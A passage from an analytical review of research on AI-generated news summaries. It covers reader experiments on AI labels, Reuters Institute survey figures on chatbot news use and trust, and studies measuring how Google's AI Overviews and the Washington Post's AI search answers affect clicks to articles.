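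*Man vs. machine* (2026), a multi-country experiment with blog posts about research, separated the effect of the label from that of the text by varying both the named author and the real one. People reported less intention to engage with AI-written posts, whoever they believed the author to be. However, their intended engagement with AI-written posts was slightly higher when the label was truthful than when it named a human author. The AI label therefore had a positive effect, as in Switzerland, but a much weaker one, while the AI-written text had a negative effect. The two experiments' results may not conflict, because engagement in this one meant things like sharing the post or looking up the studies it cited, which take more effort than reading another few paragraphs. Still, the results make it risky to expect that telling people about AI will generally get them to read more.

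Gilardi and colleagues have become more cautious. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Disclosure of AI-Generated News Increases Engagement but Does Not Reduce Aversion*. The title of the 2026 version begins with quality and refers only to "intended engagement", and in the new introduction they warn against concluding that disclosure "enhances engagement". They still make almost exactly that claim in their conclusion, but the introduction fits the data better, because participants could only say whether they would read on and had no chance to do so.

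### From articles to cluster summaries

The AI-assisted texts come closest to a machine-generated summary. The researchers gave ChatGPT a complete article and had it fit the content into 300 words, which is much like writing a long summary of one article. It did not have to reconcile differences between outlets, such as conflicting death tolls. The researchers made the AI-generated texts from a headline alone. No summary tool works this way, although a briefing built on RSS entries with little text would come close.

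The finding about clear, competent prose probably applies to cluster summaries too. If readers don't know who wrote a summary, there is little reason to expect them to mark down its writing. Results from other countries are consistent with this. In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news* (2026), 140 journalism students in China and Vietnam rated AI-written news articles slightly above human ones for readability (5.55 against 5.43) and more clearly above them for adequate coverage (5.47 against 5.15). Their ratings for factual accuracy and use of sources did not differ significantly. These were also full articles, but the coverage rating is close to a measure of perceived adequacy.

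The credibility finding also applies to summaries, mainly as a warning. If people rate a text generated from a headline as highly as the original reported article, we cannot use their ratings to tell whether a summary is faithful to its sources. This is even more of a problem when a summary of a cluster of articles leaves out a disagreement between two newspapers.

Equal liveliness is less likely to hold for summaries. The Swiss texts were all of similar length and imitated SRF's style, while a summary has to drop the anecdotes and quotations that make an article vivid. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with one-article summaries by three browsers. The summary was less engaging than the original for 78% of the most engaging articles, and more engaging for about 40% of the least engaging ones. The browsers made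 between 76% and 83% of unclear articles clearer. Readers might therefore rate a summary above its source on the Swiss experiment's measure of expertise, but below it on readability.

The Swiss finding on willingness to continue reading applies least to news summaries. The participants had half a text and were considering whether to read the other half, by the same author. A cluster summary is already complete, and reading on means opening an article that somebody else wrote. Curiosity about how a machine writes is no reason to open that article and, if anything, might lead people to read more summaries instead. The Swiss result is therefore no reason for publishers to expect that an AI label on a summary will increase click-through.

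### Trusting a summary nobody has read

The Swiss researchers kept readers' beliefs about authorship out of the quality ratings. By contrast, ter Hoeve and colleagues asked about authorship without showing anyone a text, in a survey of Dutch students about ready-made study summaries. After the students had described a helpful summary, real or imagined, the researchers asked them to suppose that a computer had made it and that it met every need they had listed.

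Just over half of the students (52%) said it would make no difference to them whether a human or a computer had made the summary. Almost all of them added that the computer's summary had to be as good as a human's, although the question had already told them to assume this. Most of those who did see a difference doubted that a computer could find the relevant information. One student preferred the computer because they thought it more objective.

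However, when the researchers asked students which summary they would trust more, significantly more chose the human one than either the computer's or "no difference". Even science and technology students did so, though they had been the most likely to say that authorship didn't matter. Ter Hoeve and colleagues conclude that the students did not fully believe the summaries were equally good, as they had been asked to imagine. That seems right, and hypothetical questions generally have this problem, since people cannot set aside what they expect of computers just because they are asked to.

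The wording also favoured the human. That answer option gave "a teacher or a good performing fellow student" as examples, people who know what will be in the exam. The alternative was just "a computer", and the survey dates from 2020, when few students had seen a language model write anything. A news reader choosing between an unknown sub-editor and a current model faces a different choice. The answers show that someone can call authorship irrelevant and still trust the human more, but they don't measure how far people trust news summaries today.

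Although students distrusted computers, they did not necessarily want to go back to the original texts. One wrote that an ideal summary would be good enough "to fully replace the original" texts because it saved time. Others wanted a summary linked to its source. When asked what a digital assistant should be able to do with a summary, students favoured adding detail and answering questions about the content.

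### Guessing who wrote a research abstract

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed abstracts of research papers to 69 readers and recorded what they believed about the author. All the readers had some background in machine learning, and most held or were working towards a doctorate. The researchers chose 150 machine-learning papers from before the release of ChatGPT, so that a human had almost certainly written each original abstract. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, then produced two alternatives. It edited the human abstract for one and wrote the other from the full text of the paper, so the second version is a generative summary of a single document.

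Half of the readers were asked which of the three kinds of abstract they were reading. They were right in 35 of 98 cases, or 36%, when blind guessing would give 33%. They labelled only ten abstracts as wholly machine-written, and three of those were. Of the 33 abstracts that the model had written alone, they attributed 20 to a human working alone. Yet they reported moderate confidence in their guesses. One reader praised an abstract written by Llama as the work of "a well educated researcher", and another blamed a language model for complicated phrases that a human had written.

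If people with this training cannot recognise the output of a small model from 2024, ordinary news readers are unlikely to recognise the output of a current one. This supports the Swiss finding, since readers who cannot tell the texts apart have little basis for rating them differently.

The effect of belief is harder to establish. Readers rated each abstract on statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy", from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings from the readers who had to guess, sorted by what they took the abstract to be:

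| | Believed machine-written | Believed human-written | Believed machine-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Clarity | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Engagement | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Conciseness | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Average ratings differed little between abstracts that readers believed were human-written and those they believed were machine-written, and the supposedly machine-written ones scored higher on trust and clarity. Akpinar and colleagues nevertheless see a clear preference for supposedly human-written abstracts, because four of their five average ratings were significantly above zero, compared with two for supposedly machine-written abstracts. But these tests compare each average with a neutral rating, not with the averages for other groups. Readers believed only ten abstracts were machine-written, so the averages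 for that group are very uncertain and would need to be higher to reach significance. Abstracts that readers suspected had been edited seem to have received the lowest ratings, though this may also be noise.

The researchers acknowledge that the direction of cause is also unclear. A reader may rate an abstract highly because it seems human, or decide that it must be human because it reads well. One participant attributed a text to a human because it was easy to follow, which suggests the second explanation. To settle this, an experimenter has to show readers the same text, labelled at random as written by a human or a machine.

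The other half of the readers knew the true authorship from the start and gave higher trust ratings. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness about AI raises trust even in fully machine-written abstracts. But their averages show a clear rise only where a human had been involved, from 0.38 to 0.78 for human abstracts and from 0.28 to 0.83 for machine-edited ones. For abstracts the model had written alone, trust rose from 0.51 to 0.54. The 0.54 passes the significance threshold and the 0.51 does not, but a rise of 0.03 on a scale from −2 to +2 is practically nothing.

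The sample probably matters here, since all of these readers had used language models and the researchers classed 39% of them as strong supporters of disclosure who were otherwise positive about AI. Labels can do harm with a more general public, as Altay and Gilardi found with headlines in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024).

The readers' comments suggest another reason for the higher trust. Those who had to guess the author spent much of their attention looking for signs of machine writing, such as odd phrasing, while those who knew the author wrote more about missing results and numbers. The researchers encouraged this search by asking readers to guess, but someone skimming a news feed may never wonder who wrote the summary.

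## What the public says about AI summaries of news: the Reuters Institute surveys of 2025 and 2026

Experiments such as the Swiss one show how people react to a text researchers give them, but researchers need surveys to find out how many people want AI summaries or ever see one. The largest of these surveys come from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford University.

Respondents answered these surveys without seeing any sample text. Most of the questions are about chatbot answers, a few are about summaries of single articles, and only one comes close to covering summaries of a cluster of news articles.

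### Two series of surveys

The *Digital News Report* is a yearly survey of how people get their news. For the 2026 edition, the polling company YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people for the Reuters Institute (2026), about 2,000 in each of 48 markets (countries, plus places such as Hong Kong). Some questions were asked in fewer markets, so the chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), covers 45 markets on how people use chatbots for news and 27 on whether they click through to the news sources.

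The other series covers fewer countries but has more questions about AI. It began in 2024 with Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) describes the second round, and *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026) adds Australia, Finland and Norway. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people per country between 14 August and 28 September 2026, according to a set of reading notes on the 2026 report (fg-zettelkasten, 2026).

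YouGov fills quotas for traits such as age, gender and region from people who answer surveys online, so the samples are not random and exclude people who are offline. The researchers treat differences of up to two percentage points as meaningless.

Simon (2026), one of the researchers, gives the main results of the latest round in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. The table shows the share of people who said they had done each thing in the past week.

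| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a generative AI tool | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used one to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Used one to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

(The 38% apparently covers all nine countries, and the other figures the original six.) The *Digital News Report* found a similar figure for news, with 10% of people using chatbots to get it weekly in 2026, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Looking things up with AI is now ordinary, but only a minority of people get news from it, though that minority is growing fast.

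### How many people want summaries, and how many see them

The 2025 *Digital News Report* gave people a list of things that AI might do with the news and asked which interested them. Summaries of articles came first, with 27%, ahead of translation (24%) and better recommendations (21%). Some newspapers mistook this interest for actual use. The Star's *Poll finds public turning to AI bots for news updates* (2025) reported that 27% already used AI to summarise articles, which is hard to reconcile with its own report that 7% used AI to find news.

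A quarter of the public is a lot of potential readers, but nearly three quarters did not pick even the most popular option on the list. Expressing interest in a survey also takes little effort, and people who tick "summaries" may, like the Dutch students, imagine more uses for them than they would have in practice.

Actual use is much lower. In 2026, 34% of those who used chatbots for news said they asked them for summaries. Since about 10% of people use chatbots for news, that is between 3% and 4% of people. Among the same chatbot users, 42% asked follow-up questions, 35% asked for the latest news, 33% asked how reliable a news source was, and 30% had chatbots make the news easier to understand. Follow-up questions were the most common use in 33 of the 45 markets, but summaries were the most common in Canada and the United Kingdom.

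Of the people who used chatbots for news, 42% said they did so for more depth or explanation, 39% because it was faster, 36% to have complicated stories summarised, and 35% to compile stories from different outlets. The last group, three or four people in a hundred overall, is the closest either survey series comes to showing demand for cluster summaries. Chatbot use for news is more common among heavy news consumers, at 18% of "news lovers", the most intensive group, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Someone who already reads four newspapers has an obvious use for a tool that combines them, but it is less clear that someone who reads none would want one.

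Many more people come across AI summaries without asking for them. Simon reports that 57% of people in the nine countries had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in the past week, mostly on search engines, and that 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. These bullet points usually sit at the top of one article, as in the *Wall Street Journal*, so most of the 20% had probably seen a summary of a single article. The true figure could be higher or lower than 20%, because people may not notice that AI wrote the bullet points, or may assume it did when an editor wrote them. Only 24% remembered seeing any content labelled as made with the help of AI.

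### Trust among users and everyone else

In the 2026 *Digital News Report*, 20% of people said they trusted news from AI chatbots. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, lists the other trust figures: 37% trust most news most of the time, 32% trust news they find through search engines, and 22% trust news on social media, about the same as for chatbots. People seem to trust news less whenever it reaches them through another company, so AI may account for only part of the low figure.

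The average also hides a wide gap. Of the people who use chatbots, 44% trust the news they provide, compared with 17% of those who don't. These numbers fit together if "users" means the 10% who use chatbots for news, since 44% of a tenth plus 17% of nine tenths is 19.7%. If it meant everybody who uses a chatbot for anything, the overall figure would have to be a good deal higher than 20%. For 1,000 people, the results look like this:

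| | Trust chatbot news | Don't say they trust it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Don't use them for news | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Total | 197 | 803 | 1,000 |

Of the 197 people who trust chatbot news, 22% use it. Of the other 803, 7% do. Trust and use clearly go together, but loosely. Most people who trust chatbot news don't use it, and more than half of those who use it don't say they trust it. (Not all of those 56 distrust it. Some have no opinion either way, and Simon notes that many people hold no strong views on whether AI output is trustworthy.)

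The link between trust and use may exist because people who believe a chatbot will get the news right are more willing to ask it, or because people who try a chatbot find its answers sensible and come to trust it.

The Reuters Institute's chapter takes the 44% as a sign that users think the technology "performs reasonably well", which suggests that trust comes from experience. But it also argues that trust helps determine who uses chatbots at all. In markets where more people trust chatbot news, more people use it, and this correlation is much stronger than the one for social media. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that people ask chatbots for news deliberately but run into news on social media while doing something else, so they can keep using social media for news without trusting it.

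That is a reasonable explanation of why the link is stronger for chatbots, but it doesn't settle which way the cause runs, because people also have more chance to form an opinion of a product they choose deliberately.

A survey that questions each person once cannot show whether trust causes use or use causes trust either. Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people who have never seen a chatbot show why. In the first group, trust causes use. Of the 197 people inclined to trust a chatbot with the news, 22% start using one, compared with 7% of the rest, and nobody's opinion changes. In the second group, 170 people are inclined to trust chatbots, but this does not affect who tries one. A hundred people start using them because they are quick. Seventeen of these already trusted chatbots, and another 27 come to trust them after good experiences, so here use causes trust. If YouGov then surveyed both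 groups, it would get the table above each time.

Other explanations could produce the same table. People who tried a chatbot, caught it in a mistake and gave up now count as non-users, so the 44% leaves out the most disappointed users. A third factor, such as age or knowledge of AI, may also affect both trust and use. In the youngest group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. The notes on fg-zettelkasten report that people who knew more about AI were more aware of the tools, but that at equal levels of awareness they used and trusted them slightly less, because they knew more about AI's limitations. Comparing countries has the same problem, since they differ in age, press freedom and how much people already rely on platforms for news.

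Repeating the survey every year does little to show whether chatbot use affects trust or trust affects chatbot use, because YouGov reports yearly totals and not how individuals changed. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they started using chatbots, or give a random group access and compare their trust with everyone else's some months later.

### Convenience and reliability

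In the nine-country survey, 64% said they used AI because it gave them faster or easier answers, and 56% liked being able to ask questions in ordinary language. Only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Simon calls convenience the "main reason", but the three shares add up to 141%, so people could evidently choose more than one, and we don't know which mattered most to each of them.

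The other 79% do not necessarily think AI is unreliable, because the option was comparative. Someone who believes a chatbot is about as accurate as a newspaper, and uses it because it is quicker, could leave that box unticked. Most users seem to believe something like this, since 72% of those who used AI for news said they trusted the answers. Trust was a little higher for factual questions (75%) and advice (76%).

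The gap between the 72% and the *Digital News Report*'s 44% probably has more to do with the different questions than with the different countries surveyed. Trusting "news from AI chatbots" as a category is different from trusting the answers one got last week. People often trust the particular thing they chose more than the category it belongs to, just as they may distrust "the media" but believe their own newspaper.

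On balance, the figures suggest that people can start using AI for convenience, without much confidence in it. They probably come to trust it somewhat afterwards, and people who don't trust it at all probably avoid it. The figures don't show whether the trust is deserved.

### Comfort with news made by AI

People are far less positive about newsrooms using AI. In 2026, 12% said they were very or somewhat comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 19% with news made mostly by AI under some human oversight (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). People in every country surveyed preferred human involvement and were especially uncomfortable with AI in commentary and opinion. According to the notes on fg-zettelkasten, 67% were comfortable with news made by humans.

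Coats (2026), in *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds*, points out that the 12% comfort figure has not changed since 2024. The share of people who used AI for news tripled in the same period. If using AI made people trust it, we might expect comfort to have risen too.

The share of users rose by six percentage points. If each new user became 27 points more likely to feel comfortable, which is the whole gap in trust between users and non-users, the overall share of people who feel comfortable would rise by 0.06 × 27, or 1.6 points. The researchers disregard changes of up to two points, so the lack of a visible rise is compatible both with use increasing trust and with trust leading to use.

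It is also unclear what answers to the comfort question show about summaries. For a cluster summary, human reporters found the facts and software wrote the text, often with nobody checking it before publication. A respondent might class that as news made entirely by AI, or as human news in a shorter form. The question was also about an idea, while the Swiss readers rated actual texts before they knew who had written them and found nothing to object to. The same person could be uncomfortable with the idea and still have no objection to the texts.

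Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who wrote the reports with Simon and Fletcher, tried to explain the scepticism in a talk to Nordic journalists, *What's in it for me (as a member of the public)?* (Nielsen, 2026). Nielsen said that people assume news organisations already use AI a great deal and expect it to make news cheaper to produce but less trustworthy. The largest group, though not necessarily a majority, believe it will make news worse for them. People are more hopeful about search engines and social media companies. Nielsen suggests this is partly because newspapers publicise their own mistakes with AI, and each other's, while technology companies mostly advertise. One example is a remark that the *New York Times* attributed to Canada's opposition leader. It was really an AI-generated summary of the politician's views, which the tool had presented to the reporter as a quotation.

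Nielsen calls this an interpretation, and the surveys did not test it. Another factor, mentioned in the notes on fg-zettelkasten, is that people who are pessimistic about AI in news and politics tend to see news and political institutions as dishonest. If so, publishing fewer mistakes would not change much.

Nielsen also draws on earlier interviews and focus groups about trust in news. Journalists talked a lot about transparency, but members of the public rarely brought it up. They talked instead about whether they knew the brand, whether the news was useful to them, and whether the outlet was fair to people like them. This puts a cluster summary at a disadvantage, since it doesn't come from a single familiar newspaper.

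### The misreported 4%

In the 2026 *Digital News Report*, 4% of people across 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from AI chatbots to the original news sources. The figure was 19% for search engines and 17% for social media.

The 4% who regularly click through to original sources are a share of everyone in the survey, including the great majority who never use a chatbot for news and so have nothing to click on. Many readers will take the figure to mean that 96% of chatbot users ignore the sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* encourages that misreading in its list of key points, where it sets the claim that "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources" beside the 44% of "active users" who trust AI news. The body of the article gives the right base.

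In these 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news. The share of all respondents who click often is the share who use chatbots for news multiplied by the share of those users who click often:

$$0.04 \approx 0.09 \times p, \qquad p \approx 0.44$$

Because both numbers are rounded, the share of chatbot news users who say they click always or often could be anywhere from 37% to 53%. Press Gazette and GIJN both report it as 42%, and 42% of 9% is 3.8%, which rounds to 4%. Out of 1,000 people, 910 don't use chatbots for news, about 38 use them and say they click always or often, and about 52 use them and click less often.

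The same mistake exaggerates the gap between chatbots and search. Far more people use search engines for news, so a larger share of the whole population clicks through from them even if each user is no more likely to click. If 45% of people used search for news, for example, the 19% would also correspond to 42% of users. The Reuters Institute attributes the large gap mainly to the small number of chatbot users. The comparison is also blurred because Google had introduced AI summaries to its search results in all but one of the surveyed markets, though it withholds them for some searches about breaking news.

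National figures are easy to misread in the same way. In South Korea 8% of all respondents say they often click through from chatbots, twice the average. This is partly because more South Koreans use chatbots for news, but users there also click more. Press Gazette puts the share of users who click through at 56% in South Korea and 26% in Denmark. The sample for an average market includes only about 190 people who use chatbots for news, so the margin of error is roughly seven points either way, and probably more in countries where few people use chatbots. The gap between South Korea and Denmark is too big to be due to sampling error, but smaller differences between countries may well be.

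Some 42% of users say that they regularly open the sources. This is much better for publishers than 4%, but it may be inaccurate. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible. People may also use "often" loosely. Someone who opened a source three times last week may call that often, whether they asked the chatbot four questions or forty. Records of what people do on search pages show far fewer clicks, although search pages and chatbots are different products. The 42% also comes from early users who are keen on news, and it may fall as people with less interest in news take up chatbots.

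People already report some substitution. Those who use AI for information say they now use news less, and search engines even less.

The clicks that remain may not be spread widely. Roa Powell and Carsten Jung put 100 news questions to four AI tools in Britain and counted which news brands the answers referred to. From their counts, Nielsen calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of the brands' percentage shares. Ten brands with 10% each would score 1,000, while one brand with 40% and six with 10% each would score 2,200. Economists usually call a market above about 2,000 highly concentrated. All four tools scored far higher than search, social media, news aggregators or direct visits to news sites did in British data from 2017. Nielsen notes that the comparison is rough, because the older data tracked real people and the newer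 data came from test questions. Still, the 35% of users who want a chatbot to compile news from different outlets may be getting a narrower selection than they think.

The researchers also asked those who click why they do it. Wanting more detail was the most common reason on every platform, though fewer people gave it for chatbots (51%) than for search (59%) or social media (60%). Chatbot users were more likely than the others to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about the source. The Reuters Institute sees this as a sign that chatbots leave people slightly more satisfied with the amount of information and slightly more doubtful about where it came from. That fits the trust figures, which show that fewer than half of users say they trust what they are reading. The difference could also reflect who uses chatbots for news, since people who follow the news closely may check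 more wherever they read it.

Readers who click for more detail need different links from readers who click to check a claim. A reader who wants to know more about the warehouse fire can open any of the three articles, but one who doubts that managers locked the exits needs a link to the article that quoted the union official.

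## What people do when a search page gives them a summary

About four in ten people who get news from chatbots say they regularly open the sources, but records of what people do on Google's results pages show far less clicking. The best-known are in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025). It covers Google's AI search summaries, called AI Overviews, few of which cite news articles.

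### A month of searches

Pew used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches. The software logged the address of every page they visited but not its contents, so Pew could not tell directly who had seen a summary. It had a web-scraping service repeat every search in April and save the first page of results, with the text of any summary and up to three of its sources. Summaries appeared for 12,593 searches, or 18%. The typical summary had 67 words, and 88% cited three or more sources.

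The researchers then counted a click if the next address a person visited matched a link in the summary or the ordinary results. They counted the session as over if the person left the browser for at least five seconds.

| What people did next | Pages with a summary | Pages without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
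| Searched again or went elsewhere | about 65% | about 69% |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.)

Repeating the searches weeks later must have caused some errors, because some pages that showed a Google summary in March will have had none by April, and others will have gained one. If those errors were random, they made pages with and without summaries look more alike than they were. The 1% is also approximate, because it leaves out clicks on any source after the third but includes clicks on ordinary results that the summary also cited.

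People clicked no links on about 91% of the search pages that had summaries, compared with 85% of the pages that didn't.

### Would they have clicked anyway?

The pages with and without summaries came from different kinds of search, so the difference in clicks doesn't by itself show that people read the summary instead of the websites. Summaries appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words, 53% of searches of ten words or more, and 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why". People with a quick question may click less whether or not they see a summary.

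Differences like this could produce Pew's figures by themselves. Suppose that summaries have no effect at all, and that people click a result on 5% of pages when they want a quick fact and on 16% otherwise. If quick facts make up 70% of the searches with a summary and 10% of the rest, the click rates in per cent are

$$0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 16 = 8.3 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 16 = 14.9$$

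which is almost exactly what the researchers found.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues later tested part of this explanation in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). Their model of the same data accounted for the length and form of each search and for some people clicking more than others. In the model, the odds of clicking a result (the ratio of clicks to non-clicks) were roughly half as high with a summary, about the same reduction as in the raw figures. The odds of ending the session were 1.6 times as high with a summary, compared with 1.8 in the raw figures. For searches that began with a question word, they were only about 1.2 times as high, so some of the early exits probably reflect the kind of search. The model could not account for what people wanted, and Chapekis and colleagues state that their data cannot show cause and effect.

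The study provides little information about news in particular. Only 5% of the summaries linked to a news website. Google withholds summaries for some searches about breaking news, and according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), it does not publish its criteria for showing them. Someone who searched for the warehouse fire on the day it happened might have seen only ordinary links.

Google rejected the study when it came out, calling the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. It said it had seen no significant drop in the visits it sends to websites. CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that worldwide search traffic had fallen by 15% in a year. Totals like these can't show whether summaries reduce visits, because they also change when people move to chatbots or when Google alters its rankings.

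### Hiding the summaries at random

Only some kinds of search trigger a summary, so researchers have to remove summaries at random to isolate their effect. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this with a Chrome extension. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and followed each for two weeks. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For 374, the extension deleted every summary before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The rest used AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search. In each of the first two groups, over 95% of people noticed no change to Google or weren't sure.

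The extension also recorded which searches would have had a summary, so the researchers could compare like with like.

| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that trigger a summary** | | |
| Clicks to other websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **All other searches** | | |
| Clicks to other websites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
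| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

Summaries therefore reduced clicks by 38% where they appeared. The other searches serve as a check because the extension changed nothing there, and the small differences between the groups in those searches are not statistically significant. In a later version with slightly different data, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. The trade news site PPC Land gives the revised figures as 0.37 clicks per search with summaries and 0.62 without.

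The table also shows that a simple comparison like Pew's would have been only slightly misleading here. Among people who saw summaries, searches with one led to 40% fewer clicks than searches without (0.38 against 0.63), close to the true effect of 38%. When summaries were hidden, searches that would have shown one drew about as many clicks as other searches. The kind of search mattered a little more for the share of searches that ended without a click, where the simple comparison gives a gap of 22 percentage points and the experiment gives 18. The worry about Pew's study was reasonable, but in this sample the summaries account for most of the gap.

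The 38% applies only to searches that trigger a summary, which were about 42% of the total. Over all searches, people made 0.52 clicks per search with summaries and 0.64 without, a reduction of 19%. Both groups made about the same number of searches, so people did not compensate by searching more.

Estimates for a single website can be much lower. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, where readers presumably saw fewer summaries. According to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, the study found that summaries cut visits from search engines by about 5%, and Google disputes the measure it used. The figure covers all visits from search, including those from pages without a summary, so it should be well below 38%. The study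 had no random assignment, and Wikipedia is one of the sites that Google's summaries cite most.

Over 80% of the summaries in the experiment were at the very top of the page, and nearly all of the effect came from these. When the extension hid them, clicks per search rose from 0.32 to 0.60, and clicks on the first result rose from 0.12 to 0.23. Hiding summaries further down the page made no difference (0.68 and 0.69 clicks per search). Agarwal and Sen point out that Google chooses the position, so the searches with lower summaries may be different kinds of searches from those with summaries at the top.

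Google says that the remaining clicks are more valuable because people who click after reading a summary are more interested in the website. If summaries mainly removed idle clicks, the remaining visits should be longer on average. But Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in time spent on the websites or in how often people left at once. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, adds that people were no more likely to return to the search page. The lost visits seem to have been about as good as those that remained.

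It is harder to say whether people gained anything from the summaries. At the end of the two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), a commentary critical of Google, concludes that the summaries "give users nothing". The data don't support a claim that strong, because the survey asked for a general impression of Google and most people had not noticed that the summaries were missing, so saving a few seconds on each search might not have affected the ratings. Still, the same questions registered a clear drop among people using AI Mode, whose ratings were around 3, so the two groups' similar ratings show at least that people did not miss the summaries much.

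The experiment covered only desktop computers and did not separate news searches from other searches. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, discusses a second experiment, by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, titled "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience".

### A newspaper's own search page

The experiment closest to news summaries took place at the *Washington Post*. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed records of 37,561 people who used the newspaper's website search in October and early November 2024. Some saw an ordinary list of articles, and others saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five *Post* articles. Like a cluster summary, such an answer combines several news articles, but they all come from one newspaper, and the reader has asked for something specific.

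| What readers did after a search | Without AI answers | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an article from the ordinary results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened an article that the answer cited | – | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed other parts of the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Left | 21.1% | 21.3% |

Readers with AI answers opened 19% fewer articles per search, 0.81 instead of 1.00. This drop was about half the size of the one on Google. But they also searched more often, 2.26 times each instead of 1.75, so the number of articles opened per reader rose by 5%, from 1.75 to 1.84.

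Readers differed in ways that average doesn't show. Based on counts in the paper's supplement, about 60% of readers without AI answers opened at least one article after searching, compared with 55% of readers with them. Both figures exclude articles that the researchers' software could not assign to a topic. The answers seem to have replaced articles for some readers and led others to read more.

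The 14.3% isn't directly comparable with the 1% on Google. Lee and colleagues counted an article as cited if an AI answer had mentioned it earlier in the same visit, even if the reader then opened it from the ordinary list. People searching a newspaper's website have also presumably come to read that newspaper, whereas many people on Google just want a fact.

The extra searches are ambiguous too. A reader who gets an answer about a hurricane and then searches for flood insurance has become curious, but one who rephrases the same question probably got a bad answer. The records show more searching in both cases. The *Post* gains commercially from repeated searches because they all lead to its own articles, but Lee and colleagues note that extra searches on Google may only increase the use of Google.

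Their boldest claim is that readers with AI answers consumed 82% more information. To get this figure, they counted every answer on the screen as equal to an opened article, whether or not anyone read it. Measured in words, the increase was 14%, from 1,710 to 1,953 per reader, with about half of it coming from the articles. Time spent on article pages rose by 6%. These measures are more believable, and they still show no overall loss of reading.

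The random assignment is less certain than in the Chrome experiment. The *Post* ran the test itself and did not disclose how it assigned readers, and the two groups differed slightly before their first search. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results.

### Summaries above articles

When a newspaper prints a summary above an article, the reader has already opened the article, so publishers look at whether people keep reading. Publishers that have discussed their results say that readers do keep going.

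NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, puts AI summaries in an expandable box after its journalists check them. The Reuters Institute's *How Norway's public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences* gives figures for 89 articles in one week of May 2024. Readers who opened the box spent a median of 49 seconds on the page, compared with 25 seconds for those who didn't. But people who open the box are likely to be more interested in the story already, and reading half a dozen bullet points might take 15 or 20 seconds. The Institute also reports that readers opened the box on 19% of page views, although its own counts (359,000 clicks in 1.2 million views) give 30%.

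*Aftonbladet*, a Swedish daily, found in 2023 that people spent longer on articles with summaries than on those without (Majid, *Swedish daily Aftonbladet finds people spend longer on articles with AI-generated summaries*). Its deputy editor gave no times, and the newspaper may have added summaries to longer or more important articles, which could explain the difference. The *Financial Times* lets readers request a summary from a toolbar. Its chief executive said this had led more people to read further into articles, but the report of his remarks gives no figures (Thorpe, 2026, *Which audience-facing AI initiatives are publishers seeing success with?*).

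NRK and the *Financial Times* offer the same explanation, that a summary helps people decide whether an article is worth their time. *Aftonbladet*'s deputy editor thinks readers who get a general understanding of an article at the start are more likely to read the whole text. Both ideas may be right. A publisher could easily test whether summaries lead to more reading by showing them to a random half of its readers, but none of the three has published such a test. The *Wall Street Journal* said in November 2024 that it was running randomised comparisons of this kind, known as A/B tests, according to Talking Biz News, but the report gives no results. The *New York Times* has not published any results from its search page either, according to The Next Web's *The New York Times is testing AI summaries on readers*. Publishers with disappointing results also have less reason to talk about them,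 so the favourable reports from the others should be discounted somewhat.

### Low trust, few clicks

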